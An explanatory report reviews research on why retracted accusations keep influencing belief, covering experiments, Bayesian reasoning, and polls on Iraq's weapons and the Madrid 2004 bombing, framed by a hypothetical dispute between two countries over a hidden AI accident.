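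Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that explaining that an informant lied or made an honest error might not help, because the explanation has two effects that cancel out. Learning that the informant lied makes the claim less believable, but it also reminds readers that people in this story lie, and that the person issuing the correction might be lying too. An honest error can likewise make readers doubt the other statements in the report. Connor Desai and Reimers also cite a study by Green and Donahue, in which readers thought worse of an author who had made up a story than of one who had mixed up the facts, but continued to believe the story equally in both cases.

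The event made much more difference than the explanation. In their second experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers compared the fire with a story about a van that crashed on the way back from a music festival, supposedly because the driver had been drinking. People who read no correction mentioned the drinking about 19 times as often as people who read a plain one, compared with about 3 times as often for the fire. Each group had some 20 people, so the figure of 19 is very rough (the margin of error runs from 8 to 42), and nobody has established why the crash story was so much easier to correct. This is discouraging in one respect for a government, which can choose how to word a correction but not what sort of event the accusation was about.

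Connor Desai and Reimers also suggest that a physical explanation might work better than one about someone's mistake or motives. In Arden, that would mean showing people the burnt-out transformer as well as admitting that an analyst misread the logs.

### When it is reasonable to keep believing

The usual explanations of the continued influence effect treat lingering reliance on a retracted claim as an error. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that it can be rational. A retraction is only somebody's statement, and the listener has to weigh it against the accusation. If she has reason to doubt the retraction, she should keep some of her belief in the accusation. Hey and colleagues (2025) likewise call the effect rational when the retractor is less credible than the informant.

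Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much she should keep. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Dividing the final odds by one plus those odds turns them back into a probability.

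Suppose a viewer in a neutral country puts the probability that Belmar has had a hidden AI accident at 0.20. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) She thinks Arden's minister would be four times as likely to make the accusation if there had been an accident as if there had not. The accusation therefore raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.50. She then hears one of three replies.

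| Reply | Probability of the reply if there was a hidden accident | Probability if there was none | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmar denies it | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Arden retracts, perhaps for diplomatic reasons | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| A strong independent inspection finds nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The denial hardly changes the viewer's belief. The retraction is better evidence, but she thinks Arden might also withdraw a true accusation, perhaps to rescue a trade deal or protect a spy. She ends at 0.33, well above the 0.20 she started from. In an experiment, this gap would look just like the continued influence effect, although she has made no mistake.

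To bring her back to 0.20, the retraction would need a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which would exactly cancel the accusation. If the chance of a retraction when there was no accident stays at 0.6, the chance when there was an accident would have to be 0.15 instead of 0.3. The result therefore depends on how readily she thinks Arden would withdraw a true charge. If she thinks it would withdraw a true charge as readily as a false one, the retraction gives her no evidence either way and she stays at 0.50. If she puts the chance of it withdrawing a true charge at 0.03, she falls to about 0.05. An embarrassing retraction that gains Arden nothing should therefore convince people more than one issued on the eve of a summit.

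The inspection takes her below her starting point because it is evidence about Belmar as well as about the accusation. The example assumes that inspectors would find nine out of ten hidden accidents, but inspectors at an AI facility might find far fewer. If Arden retracted because of what the inspectors reported, multiplying the effects of the retraction and the inspection would count the same evidence twice.

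A selective retraction can even give listeners good reason to become more suspicious. Suppose Arden's minister had also accused Belmar of silencing an engineer who warned of the accident, and then withdrew only the charge about the blackout. If people assume that the ministry rechecked both charges and withdrew the one that failed, the other now looks stronger than before. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) point out in *Retractions* that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce results like this, which resemble continued influence.

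### What doubt can and cannot explain

Much of the evidence about sources fits this argument well. People who suspect a cover-up should rely more on the original claim. A credible accuser has a likelihood ratio further above 1, and a credible corrector has one further below 1, which gives the two opposite effects that Hey and colleagues measured. Those effects added together, which makes some sense because taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, although questionnaire ratings are not log odds. The Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* describes four further experiments, by Sanna and Lagnado, in which people took the reliability of both sources into account and did not cling to the false claim.

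A replacement cause should also help a Bayesian reader of the warehouse story. Once she learns about the gasoline-soaked rags, she no longer needs gas cylinders to explain the explosions, so she considers it less likely that the cylinders were there.

The lack of any effect of expertise is harder to explain. Somebody who saw whether a politician took a bribe needs no training to report it, but a biologist is more likely to know what killed the fish in a river than an equally honest layperson. The students in Ecker and Antonio's study treated experts and non-experts alike. People may weigh honesty sensibly and neglect competence, or they may not have thought much about the speaker's job.

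Another difficulty is the timing of what participants learned about the speakers. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which facts arrive does not affect the final answer. A reader who learns late that the informant is an unreliable blogger should therefore give his claim less weight and revise her belief. Participants in the waterworks experiment apparently did not do this, although a rational listener would have, unless she had forgotten the information.

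When directly compared with the Bayesian calculation, people also match it less well than the argument would suggest. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, asked 101 people how reliable they thought various speakers were, and how likely a reliable or an unreliable speaker was to make a false statement. The participants then read reports, including one in which a police officer blamed a road accident on the driver. In two of the three groups, either the original speaker or a new one retracted the claim.

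The researchers put the average estimates into a Bayesian network, which updates a set of linked probabilities after each new statement. If two equally reliable, independent speakers contradicted each other, their statements would cancel out and the probability of the claim would return to its starting level. But the second speaker knows what the first one said, and the network accounted for this. The calculated probability of the claim stayed above its starting level after the retraction. The speakers' calculated reliability fell instead, and when there were two speakers, it fell more for the second.

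The participants also trusted speakers less after a contradiction, as they should have, though on average they did not single out the second speaker. Their answers to ordinary questions about the report showed the usual continued influence effect. But when the researchers asked directly for the probability of the claim, participants gave figures below the starting level and lower than their own estimates justified by the Bayesian standard. (The starting level is uncertain because the researchers worked it out backwards from the control group's answers.) It is hard to see how a single rational degree of belief could explain both results. In the 2020 paper, Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen report that many participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few carried out the full calculation those assumptions require.

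Some people also rely on a claim even though they accept its retraction, and doubt about the retraction cannot explain their behaviour. The evidence most often offered for this shows that people remembered the correction, but not that they believed it. In Connor Desai and Reimers' first experiment, 27% of those who read a plain correction remembered it and still used the paint and gas at least once. A Bayesian could say that these readers doubted the correction.

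O'Rear and Radvansky suggested in 2020 that the continued influence effect might arise only in people who do not believe the retraction. In their second experiment, Ecker and Antonio picked out the 23 cases in which a student gave a trustworthy expert's retraction the highest possible credibility rating. Reliance on the claim averaged 4.83 in these cases, about the same as when nobody retracted it, compared with 3.13 among students who never saw the claim. The number of cases is small, and students who rate one message highly may rate everything highly, including the original accusation. Still, a retraction that students found fully credible should have reduced their reliance on the claim more than this.

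Gonçalves and colleagues removed all doubt about the source. In their experiment, a computer put a "truth ball", either yellow or blue, into a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". Participants saw the colours of balls drawn from the box, each put back before the next draw, and estimated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. A yellow draw is 1.5 times as likely if the truth ball is yellow, so a first yellow draw should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. Sometimes the computer then revealed that an earlier draw had been a noise ball, which works as a retraction. A participant who learns this about the yellow draw should return to 50%, as they should if the next ball drawn were blue.

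Participants had no accuser to mistrust, since the computer picked at random which earlier draw to check. They also had no story that a retraction could leave with a gap. Yet retractions shifted their estimates by an average of only 3.7 percentage points, about half the 7.4-point shift from new draws that carried the same information. The result held in two baseline groups totaling 366 people, and among those who understood the task best.

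Gonçalves and colleagues think the reason is that retractions are harder to use. A blue ball is direct evidence about the truth ball, but a participant told that an earlier draw was noise has to recall its colour and work out what to undo. People took longer to process retractions and made larger errors with them. They did better when the retraction concerned the most recent draw, because they could return to their previous estimate. They also responded less to new draws after a retraction. If the same happened in Arden, evidence after the minister's correction would persuade people less than it should, even if nobody doubted her motives.

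## Whether a cleared person or group regains its reputation

When Lucas retracts the claim about the gas cylinders, readers still need a cause for the explosions, and they tend to blame the cylinders again. Clearing a person usually leaves nothing unexplained. If John did not have an affair, a reader can go back to thinking of him as an ordinary man. So the warehouse experiments do not settle whether a retracted accusation continues to harm a person's reputation, and the experiments that test this directly have produced conflicting results.

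### Politicians who stay tainted

In one of Thorson's experiments on belief echoes, participants learned of an allegation that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. Those who also saw a correction still rated the candidate lower than people who never saw the allegation. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, this happened only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. Cohen and colleagues describe a narrower exception, in which the harm may disappear when the participant shares the candidate's party and has also deliberated before judging.

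Thorson's 2013 dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, separates affective echoes from cognitive ones. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises because bad news affects a person's feelings more than its correction does. A cognitive echo arises through reasoning, when a person accepts that the claim was false but takes the fact that somebody made it as a sign that other bad things about the candidate are true. Affective echoes appeared across party lines, while cognitive ones were more likely when the claim fitted a person's existing political views.

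This no-smoke-without-fire reasoning is sometimes sound. If Arden's ministry suspects only countries that have hidden accidents before, even a mistaken accusation is some evidence that Belmar has done so. But the accusation is not evidence against Belmar if the ministry blames it for whatever goes wrong. Accusations between rivals are often closer to this second case, but people who share the ministry's suspicions are unlikely to discount them for that reason.

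Cohen and colleagues found lasting harm to politicians who were given no party. In two experiments, they showed 954 Americans a pair of social media posts about each of 27 invented candidates, whose scandals were based on false accusations against real politicians. The refutations looked like posts from a verified news outlet and explained how the false story had arisen. Right after the posts, the gap in ratings between cleared candidates and those never accused was d = 0.56 in one experiment and 0.50 in the other. About half an hour later it was 0.27 in both. In the one experiment with a later follow-up, it was still 0.27 after two days. Roughly half of the effect faded within about half an hour, and the rest showed no clear sign of fading, although two days is too short to tell what would happen over months.

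The size of the effect did not depend on participants' own party, but it was larger among people who said they relied on intuition. After two days, participants recognised the accusations better than neutral posts on the same topics, but recognised the refutations no better than neutral posts. Ratings were also lower for candidates whose posts people remembered perfectly, so forgetting does not explain the harm.

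### Strangers who recover

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, found that a retracted allegation did almost no lasting harm to a person's reputation. Their participants read about a fictitious university student who did mostly dull things, such as playing social tennis. Some also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of these later read a retraction. The retracted allegation affected neither their ratings of his character nor their predictions of how he would behave, even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. The only tentative sign of damage was in how people rated his face.

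Mickelberg and colleagues then ran four experiments of this kind, published in 2024, and again found no lasting harm. But they had asked participants to update their rating repeatedly as they read. People who do this tend to give more weight to the latest information, which here favoured the retraction. For their 2025 paper, they asked for ratings only at the end. The retracted accusation then left measurable harm in one of three experiments, in which John was accused of kicking his dog. The 2024 experiments had included the same accusation and found no lasting harm from it.

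The true effect may be small. If people always rated John 0.15 points less likable after a retraction than if nobody had accused him, an experiment with about 100 people per group would detect the loss only about a quarter of the time. Finding it in one experiment out of three would therefore not be surprising. But the results for the dog and for the neighbour's tree differ more than they usually would by chance, so the kind of accusation may also matter.

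The politicians may also have done worse than John because people had less other information about them. John's readers saw 27 statements about him, most of them harmless. Cohen's participants read a short biography of each candidate and two posts, so the scandal made up much more of what they knew. They also had 27 candidates to keep track of, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this may have left them less attention for revising their impressions.

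### Whether an accusation has to fit a story

Coherence, as Mickelberg and colleagues call it, may also explain the mixed results. On this account, an accusation keeps influencing people after it is retracted when it fits other things they know or believe about the accused. A politician from the other party taking dirty money fits what partisans already think of that party, whereas nothing about a student who plays tennis suggests that he hits his girlfriend. They also cite another of their studies, in which people read about a hospital patient diagnosed with schizophrenia or major depression. People continued to judge the patient more negatively after the diagnosis was clearly retracted, perhaps because it matched an existing stigma.

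The researchers tried to make the stories about John coherent by adding a fact that was fairly innocent on its own but fit the accusation. In pilot tests, other people rated from 1 to 7 how well the fact explained the behaviour.

| Accusation | Added fact | How well it fitted | Likability if the accusation stood | Loss after the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair with his best friend's wife | John and his wife saw a marriage therapist | 4.94 | 3.77 | 0.15 |
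| Kicked his dog in the head | John and his wife took the dog to the vet with a head injury | 4.40 | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Cut down the neighbours' tree | John enjoys his river view now that the tree has gone | 5.60 | 3.80 | None |

The accusation about the tree did John no lasting harm, although its added fact fitted best. If coherence made accusations stick, this one should have harmed him most. The remaining damage to his reputation was largest for the accusation that hurt it most at first. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, and one added sentence is a weak substitute for a prejudice someone has held for years. But Ecker and Rodricks also tested an existing stereotype, through the student's name, and it made no difference.

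The coherence account is also too easy to apply after the fact. Whenever people still believe an accusation after it is retracted, a researcher can probably think of a prior belief that it matched. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the belief in advance and make the same accusation against people who differ only in whether the belief applies to them.

Bad news may also be harder to undo than good news, whether or not it fits a story. In *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, van Huijstee reports that negative false claims related to COVID-19 kept influencing attitudes after they were corrected, while corrected positive claims left people with a lower opinion than they had before hearing them. If this applies to states, both a withdrawn accusation and withdrawn praise would hurt Belmar's reputation.

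### Prejudice against the accused group

The coherence account implies that a retraction works worst on people who already think badly of the accused. *Do people keep believing because they want to?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the story of the liquor-store robbery. The researchers used a questionnaire about Indigenous Australians to divide 144 students into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced half. Some students read that the police suspected Aboriginal men, others read this and a later retraction, and the rest read that the suspects were white. Half an hour later, they all answered ten questions that invited inferences, such as why the police feared they would never solve the case.

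Without a retraction, the more prejudiced students based more of their answers on the claim. The retraction reduced such answers in both groups, by about half among the more prejudiced, after which the two groups gave similar numbers of them. Both groups still gave more than students who had read about white suspects. Prejudice therefore made people use the accusation more but did not make them resist the retraction.

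A second experiment used a favourable story instead, in which an Aboriginal man persuaded a bank robber to put down his gun and the police later said that the man was not Aboriginal. The 100 students came from the top and bottom quarters of the prejudice scale, so the two groups differed much more than in the first experiment. The less prejudiced students used the claim that the man was Aboriginal more than the others did, and the retraction reduced their use of it by about 60%. Among the more prejudiced students who read the retraction, only one still mentioned an Aboriginal man, and that student assumed he had been working with the robber.

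These results suggest a different reading of many opinion polls. Suppose that 80% of the people in Arden who dislike Belmar believe the accusation, compared with 50% of everyone else, and that the correction lowers belief in both groups by 30 points. A poll taken only afterwards will find 50% against 20%, which will look as if hostile citizens refused to listen. Ecker and colleagues point out that pollsters rarely ask the question both before and after a retraction, so a gap between groups may have existed already. Their example is the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, which far more Republicans than Democrats continued to believe.

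Other studies have found that attitudes do interfere with corrections. In a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, a correction about the effects of tax cuts worked on Democrats but made Republicans believe the false claim more. A three-country study of the Iraq War found that suspicion of the official reasons for the war affected whether people stopped believing retracted news stories. However, Ecker and colleagues reanalysed their data on the fictitious plane crash and found that the retraction reduced blame of terrorists by the same amount in all readers, although those more hostile to Muslims blamed terrorists more often. Later research has mostly failed to find corrections that backfire, so the 2010 result is probably unusual.

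The evidence that prejudice doesn't make retractions less effective is not very strong either. Each group in the robbery experiment had 24 students, too few to rule out a moderate difference in how well the retraction worked. The "more prejudiced" half also scored only about as high on prejudice as the average resident of the same city. The researchers counted students' inferences about the robbers but did not ask whether the story had made the students think worse of Aboriginal people in general, so these data cannot show whether the retraction repaired the group's reputation.

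### Corrections about foreign countries

The ideal experiment for the Arden case would have one country accuse another and then withdraw the charge, and would include people who never heard the accusation, but no such experiment seems to exist. The closest is by Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*. In November 2022 they recruited 3,946 people in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, and showed them zero to three real fact-checks of claims that favoured Russia. Some of the claims accused a state of causing or hiding something. One was that the Baltic countries had sabotaged the Nord Stream gas pipeline, and another was that Estonia was protecting the murderer of Darya Dugina, the daughter of a Russian nationalist thinker.

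Reading a fact-check lowered belief in the claim by 0.21 points on average on a five-point scale. The fact-checks worked in Russia during the war, although one in Kazakhstan increased belief. However many fact-checks people read, their feelings towards Russia, Ukraine and the two presidents did not change, nor did the side they supported.

This could mean that the false claims had done lasting damage, or that no single claim had changed anyone's feelings. The study had no group that had never heard the claims, so it cannot tell which explanation is right. The corrections also came from independent fact-checkers, so they were not retractions. And people often read about accusations against their own country. Estonians, for example, judged the claims about the pipeline and the murderer, while only one of the three claims shown to Russians accused Ukraine, in that case of trading grain for weapons.

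Hostility does seem to raise initial belief in accusations against a foreign state. *Information battleground* reports an experiment in Ukraine, before the 2022 invasion, in which people read false negative news about Russia, the European Union or Tanzania. Those who perceived more conflict between Ukraine and Russia were more likely to believe the stories about Russia and less likely to believe those about the European Union.

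Anger may add to this. *Can you have it both ways?* argues that when nobody claims responsibility for an attack, people in the attacked country blame a culprit more confidently than outsiders with the same information, because anger makes them feel certain and want somebody to blame. An experiment with a fictional terrorist attack gave this argument some support. If it is right, the people of Arden, who sat in the dark for two days, would start out surer of Belmar's guilt than people in a neutral country.

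### From John to Belmar

John's reputation rests on a short list of statements, so a single sentence about a dog can lower his rating by a point and a half out of seven. An accusation should change Arden's settled opinion of Belmar less, particularly if that opinion is already low, so a retraction would have less harm to repair or leave behind. However, people who dislike Belmar could start with a very strong belief in the accusation itself. If they respond to a retraction as the Australian students did, their belief would fall about as much as everyone else's but end at a higher level.

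The no-smoke reasoning probably applies to rival states better than anything else in these experiments, because many people in Arden will have thought Belmar secretive before the minister spoke. People in a country with no strong views on Belmar are more like the people who read about John, who know little about him beyond the accusation. Their opinion of Belmar might fall further at first and recover more completely after the retraction.

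John also never finds out what people said about him, but Belmar would. A wronged public can hold its own grudge, as many Chinese people did after the cargo ship Yinhe was searched in 1993. The accuser may also lose standing at home. In two further experiments in her dissertation, Thorson found that politicians lost standing when they made false claims. None of the experiments on retracted accusations let the accused respond, so they don't measure any harm from the quarrel afterwards.

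## Public belief after the false claims about Iraq in 2003 and Madrid in 2004

The longest follow-up in the experiments on cleared politicians was two days, so researchers have to use opinion polls to track belief in an accusation over years. Polls have done this for two false accusations from the early 2000s, each among the accuser's own public. The United States and its allies accused Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) and invaded it in March 2003. A year later, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA for bombs that killed 192 people on commuter trains in Madrid. About four in ten Americans still endorsed a version of the Iraq claim in 2014, and by one estimate a third of Spaniards still believed some version of the ETA claim in 2024.

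A belief can last that long because people never fully removed it from their understanding of events or because politicians and broadcasters keep repeating it, and a poll may show the same percentage in either case.

### Twelve events from the first weeks of a war

Officials and reporters retracted many of their own reports during the invasion of Iraq. On 27 March 2003, for example, British prime minister Tony Blair said that Iraqi forces had executed allied prisoners of war, and British defence officials substantially qualified the claim the next day. Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (2005), used such stories to study retractions outside the laboratory. Between mid-April and early May 2003, 872 people at universities in the United States (302), Australia (158) and Germany (412) filled in a questionnaire about the war. The United States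 and Australia belonged to the coalition, while Germany opposed the invasion.

The questionnaire described twelve events. Four were thought to be true, such as an Iraqi missile damaging a shopping centre in Kuwait City. Another four had appeared in the news as fact but were later retracted or corrected: the capture of an Iraqi general, the execution of prisoners, a civilian uprising in Basra, and the surrender or capture of a division of about 8,000 soldiers. The researchers made up the last four, including one in which retreating Iraqi troops poisoned a water supply station outside Baghdad.

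Participants rated from 0 to 4 whether they had heard of each event and whether it was true, with 2 meaning unsure. Several pages later in the questionnaire, those who had heard of an event also rated how certain they were that it had since been retracted. The table gives the average truth ratings. For true and retracted events, it includes only people who had heard of them.

| Type of event | Germany | Australia | United States |
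|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.02 | 3.13 | 3.02 |
| Reported, then retracted | 1.98 | 2.16 | 2.51 |
| Invented | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.83 |

The invented events can roughly stand in for claims that people never heard, and the true ones for claims that nobody retracted. By this measure, the retracted events kept about 27% of their credibility in Germany, 33% in Australia and 57% in the United States. These figures are rough because the three rows describe different events, some of which may have sounded more plausible than others.

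Some people remembered a retracted event and also knew about the retraction. The 50 Germans in this group tended to think the event was false. The 29 Australians gave similar ratings, though there were too few to be sure. The 62 Americans thought it was true, with an average rating 1.34 standard deviations above the midpoint. Among Germans and Australians, people who were more certain of a retraction believed the event less. Among Americans, certainty about the retraction was unrelated to belief, and the best predictor of belief was how well they remembered the event.

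Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the difference to suspicion about the war. They asked participants to rate six possible reasons for it. Americans rated the destruction of Iraq's weapons above the other five, at 3.14 out of 4, while Australians gave it 2.38 and Germans 1.96. The researchers treated a low rating for this reason as a sign of suspicion. Knowing about a retraction was associated with lower belief mainly among suspicious people, whatever their country. Separate estimates for each country raised the share of variation explained only slightly, from 31% to 35%.

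Earlier experiments found that people who distrust a retraction keep more of their belief in the original claim. In the Iraq study, people who were suspicious of the accuser gave up the claim more easily. If the same holds in Arden, the minister's correction should work best on citizens who already doubted her reasons for accusing Belmar.

However, the study cannot show that suspicion made the retractions work. Nobody measured what participants believed before the retractions, so many Germans may never have believed the stories. Someone who always thought a story was propaganda might also guess that it had been retracted, so certainty about a retraction could accompany disbelief even if the retraction changed nobody's mind. The participants were mostly in their early twenties and came from a handful of campuses. Blair's officials qualified his claim about the prisoners without clearly withdrawing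 it, so an American who kept believing it was not necessarily unreasonable.

Participants also answered a question about whether anyone had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Several news reports had announced possible finds, usually describing them as tentative, and later reports had disconfirmed every one. On average, all three samples leaned towards the right answer, but 34% of the Americans, 17% of the Australians and 5% of the Germans remembered a discovery that had not happened. Several weeks of repeated false alarms might explain these answers, but years of political argument cannot, because the invasion had begun less than two months earlier.

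### Polls on Iraq's weapons

Americans had heard the accusation many times before the war. The Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* recounts that President George W. Bush and his senior officials spent more than a year describing the dangers that Iraq posed. The retraction was much less clear and had no single date. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for the weapons, told the Senate that almost everyone had been wrong. His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that autumn that Iraq had no stockpiles when the war began. Bush conceded in December 2005 that much of the intelligence had been wrong.

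The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* gives a June 2003 result from the polling company Harris, and Truthdig's *Half of U.S. Says Iraq Had WMD's* gives two later ones. Democracy Now!'s *Poll* covers a survey from April 2004. The most recent figure comes from *Ignorance, Partisanship Drive False Beliefs about Obama, Iraq* (2015), a telephone survey of 964 adults by Fairleigh Dickinson University's PublicMind.

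| Date | What people said they believed | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the war began | 69% |
| April 2004 | Iraq had them before the invasion | 45% |
| 2005 | Iraq had them when the United States invaded | 36% |
| July 2006 | The same | 50% |
| December 2014 | American forces found an active weapons programme | 42% |

Belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction roughly halved in the first two years, then rose by 14 points in one year, to 50% in 2006. Harris carried out the 2006 survey just after the release of a Defense Department intelligence report, which revealed that coalition troops had recovered about 500 ageing chemical munitions. These dated from before the 1991 Gulf War and were not the arsenal that the Bush administration had described. Still, the 50% includes some people who had heard about these munitions, and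 their answer was not entirely wrong.

The 2014 question was different, so the result can't be read as a further fall from 50% to 42%. The claim that troops *found* an active programme is stronger than the claim that weapons existed. But people who only leaned towards the claim could choose "probably true", and 31% did, while only 11% called it definitely true. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out, but that cannot account for most of the 42%, since only 13% of the same sample agreed that the Secret Service was intentionally leaving President Barack Obama unprotected.

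In the PublicMind survey, 51% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats believed that troops had found a weapons programme. So did 52% of people who got news from Fox and 14% of those who got it from its liberal rival MSNBC. Among people who could not answer any of three basic questions about the government, 46% believed it, compared with 20% of those who answered all three correctly. LobeLog's *89% of Republicans Think Iran Nuclear Attack on Israel Likely* reports that in an earlier poll, probably from 2012, 63% of Republicans said Iraq had the weapons at the time of the invasion.

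Only people who have heard a retraction can show the continued influence effect, and many Americans apparently had not heard this one. *Americans Continue to Believe Iraq Supported Al-Qaeda, Had WMD*, a report by the Program on International Policy Attitudes, found that in the summer of 2004, 60% of respondents thought the Bush administration was still saying that Iraq had actual weapons of mass destruction just before the war. Another 20% thought it was saying that Iraq had a major programme to develop them. As far as most respondents knew, the administration had not withdrawn the accusation. Their belief in it that year is better evidence of how poorly the correction had spread than of how memory works.

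By 2023 the accusers' reputation had suffered. In a YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans that More in Common published in *Operation Iraqi Freedom at 20* (2023), 60% agreed that political leaders had lied to the American people to justify the war, and 19% disagreed. The question did not mention weapons, so some who agreed may have had other lies in mind.

### Whether corrections backfire

The best-known evidence that a correction can strengthen a false belief also concerns Iraq's weapons. It comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, the same paper that contains the experiment on tax cuts. In 2005, 130 students read a news article in which Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article included Duelfer's finding that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an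 active production programme. Conservatives who read about this finding agreed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. Students rated a statement that Iraq had large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived. A student who trusts the president and has just learned that the searchers found nothing can reconcile the two by supposing that Saddam moved the weapons, which is more or less what the statement said. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006, they dropped the part about hiding. Conservatives as a whole no longer showed the effect, which appeared only among those conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem.

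Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for the effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) describes their five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many chosen because they divided Americans along party lines. They found no correction that reliably backfired. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that backfiring does not explain why false political beliefs last. He thinks corrections usually work at first, but their effect then fades or is outweighed by politicians and media who keep promoting the claim.

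So a government has little reason to fear that an honest correction will make things worse. The wording of the 2005 question still matters for accusations of concealment, because people who believe them can easily explain missing evidence. If inspectors visit Belmar's laboratory and find no sign of a runaway AI system, someone in Arden can conclude that Belmar cleaned up before the inspectors came.

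### How long a correction lasts

If corrections fade, they might fade faster than the accusations they correct. Research on how long corrections last covers days and weeks rather than years, and the results are mixed. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Fact-checks tested simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom made people's beliefs more accurate, and the improvement was still detectable two weeks later. But the effects of fact-checks on false beliefs about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada were gone within weeks. One reason may be that people probably encountered COVID claims more often in daily life than most other false stories.

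Jaidka and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions. Some received links to evidence, some read a written explanation, some had a chatbot lead them through the checks by asking questions, and a control group received nothing. The chatbot gave the largest immediate improvement in telling true captions from false ones, but it was very small (d = 0.097). A week later, none of the three groups did better than the control group. In India, the people who had used the chatbot had become worse at this relative to the control group, even on captions it had never discussed with them. The experiment partly tested whether people had learned a skill, so it is only indirect evidence about retractions.

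When a correction fades, belief moves back towards the level that the accusation produced. Suppose 60% of people in Arden believe the accusation against Belmar, and the minister's correction lowers this to 35%. If the correction's effect halves every two weeks, after six weeks it lowers belief by only about 3 points instead of 25, and belief is back at 57%. This is the worst case, because it assumes the accusation does not fade. In the experiments with invented politicians, about half of the accusation's remaining harm disappeared within half an hour. Nobody has established whether the accusation or the correction fades faster over longer periods. If the correction does, the minister would have to repeat it for about as long as people go on talking about the blackout.

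### Three days in Madrid

Bombs exploded in Madrid on the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before a general election. ETA was an obvious suspect. It had been attacking Spanish targets for more than three decades, and at the start of the election campaign police had arrested two of its members and accused them of planning a massive attack in the capital.

According to *Blame games* (Miller, 2022), the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, declared within hours of the bombings that there was no doubt about ETA's guilt. The prime minister, José María Aznar, telephoned the editor of the newspaper *El País* and told him several times that the government was absolutely certain. Other members of Aznar's conservative People's Party repeated the accusation over the next 56 hours.

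The head of the police bomb disposal unit says he knew that same afternoon that al-Qaeda was responsible. The explosive was white, whereas ETA used a red one. On 13 March, when police had already arrested suspects connected to al-Qaeda, the government asked the head of the intelligence service to announce that ETA was still under investigation. Thousands of people gathered outside the party's offices that evening to demand the truth before they voted. Hours before the polls opened on 14 March, Acebes acknowledged that al-Qaeda had credibly claimed responsibility and that police had arrested five people with links to it.

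Miller calls this a case of malattribution, her term for deliberately blaming the wrong party. The government had a motive. About 90% of Spaniards had opposed the invasion of Iraq, which Aznar supported, and voters might see an Islamist attack as a consequence of his policy. An attack by ETA would have suited a party that promised to be tough on the group. Miller considers the evidence of what the leaders knew, and when, only suggestive. Spain's ambassador to the United Nations later insisted that the government had acted in good faith and that every political party had blamed ETA in the first few hours.

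The People's Party lost the election, which polls had predicted it would win. It is difficult to say how much the false attribution contributed to the defeat, because the bombing itself and anger about Iraq also turned voters against the party.

### The resolution that still names ETA

The Spanish government also persuaded the United Nations to blame ETA. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings* (2004), the Security Council met from 12:35 to 12:40 p.m. on the day of the attacks and unanimously adopted Resolution 1530, which condemns the bombings as "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA". Some members later complained that Spain had used them for political manoeuvring.

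The following week the Spanish ambassador, Inocencio Arias, wrote to the Council to explain. Scoop's *Spain Explains ETA Reference After Madrid Attack* reports that he said his government had been firmly convinced of ETA's guilt and that new evidence now suggested other lines of investigation. He did not retract the accusation, and wrote that it was too early for definite conclusions. At a press briefing later that month, summarised by the United Nations (2004), he admitted that Spain had pushed the Council into a rushed conclusion and said, "We have to apologize for that." Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, told Inter Press Service and other reporters that there was a lesson in it for everybody, including the Council's members.

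The UN Security Council never amended *Resolution 1530 (2004)*, and the UN library's entry still summarises it as condemning attacks by ETA. In *Naming and Shaming*, O'Donnell (2006) calls it a "glaringly incorrect resolution" and asks what evidence the Council should require before it names a culprit.

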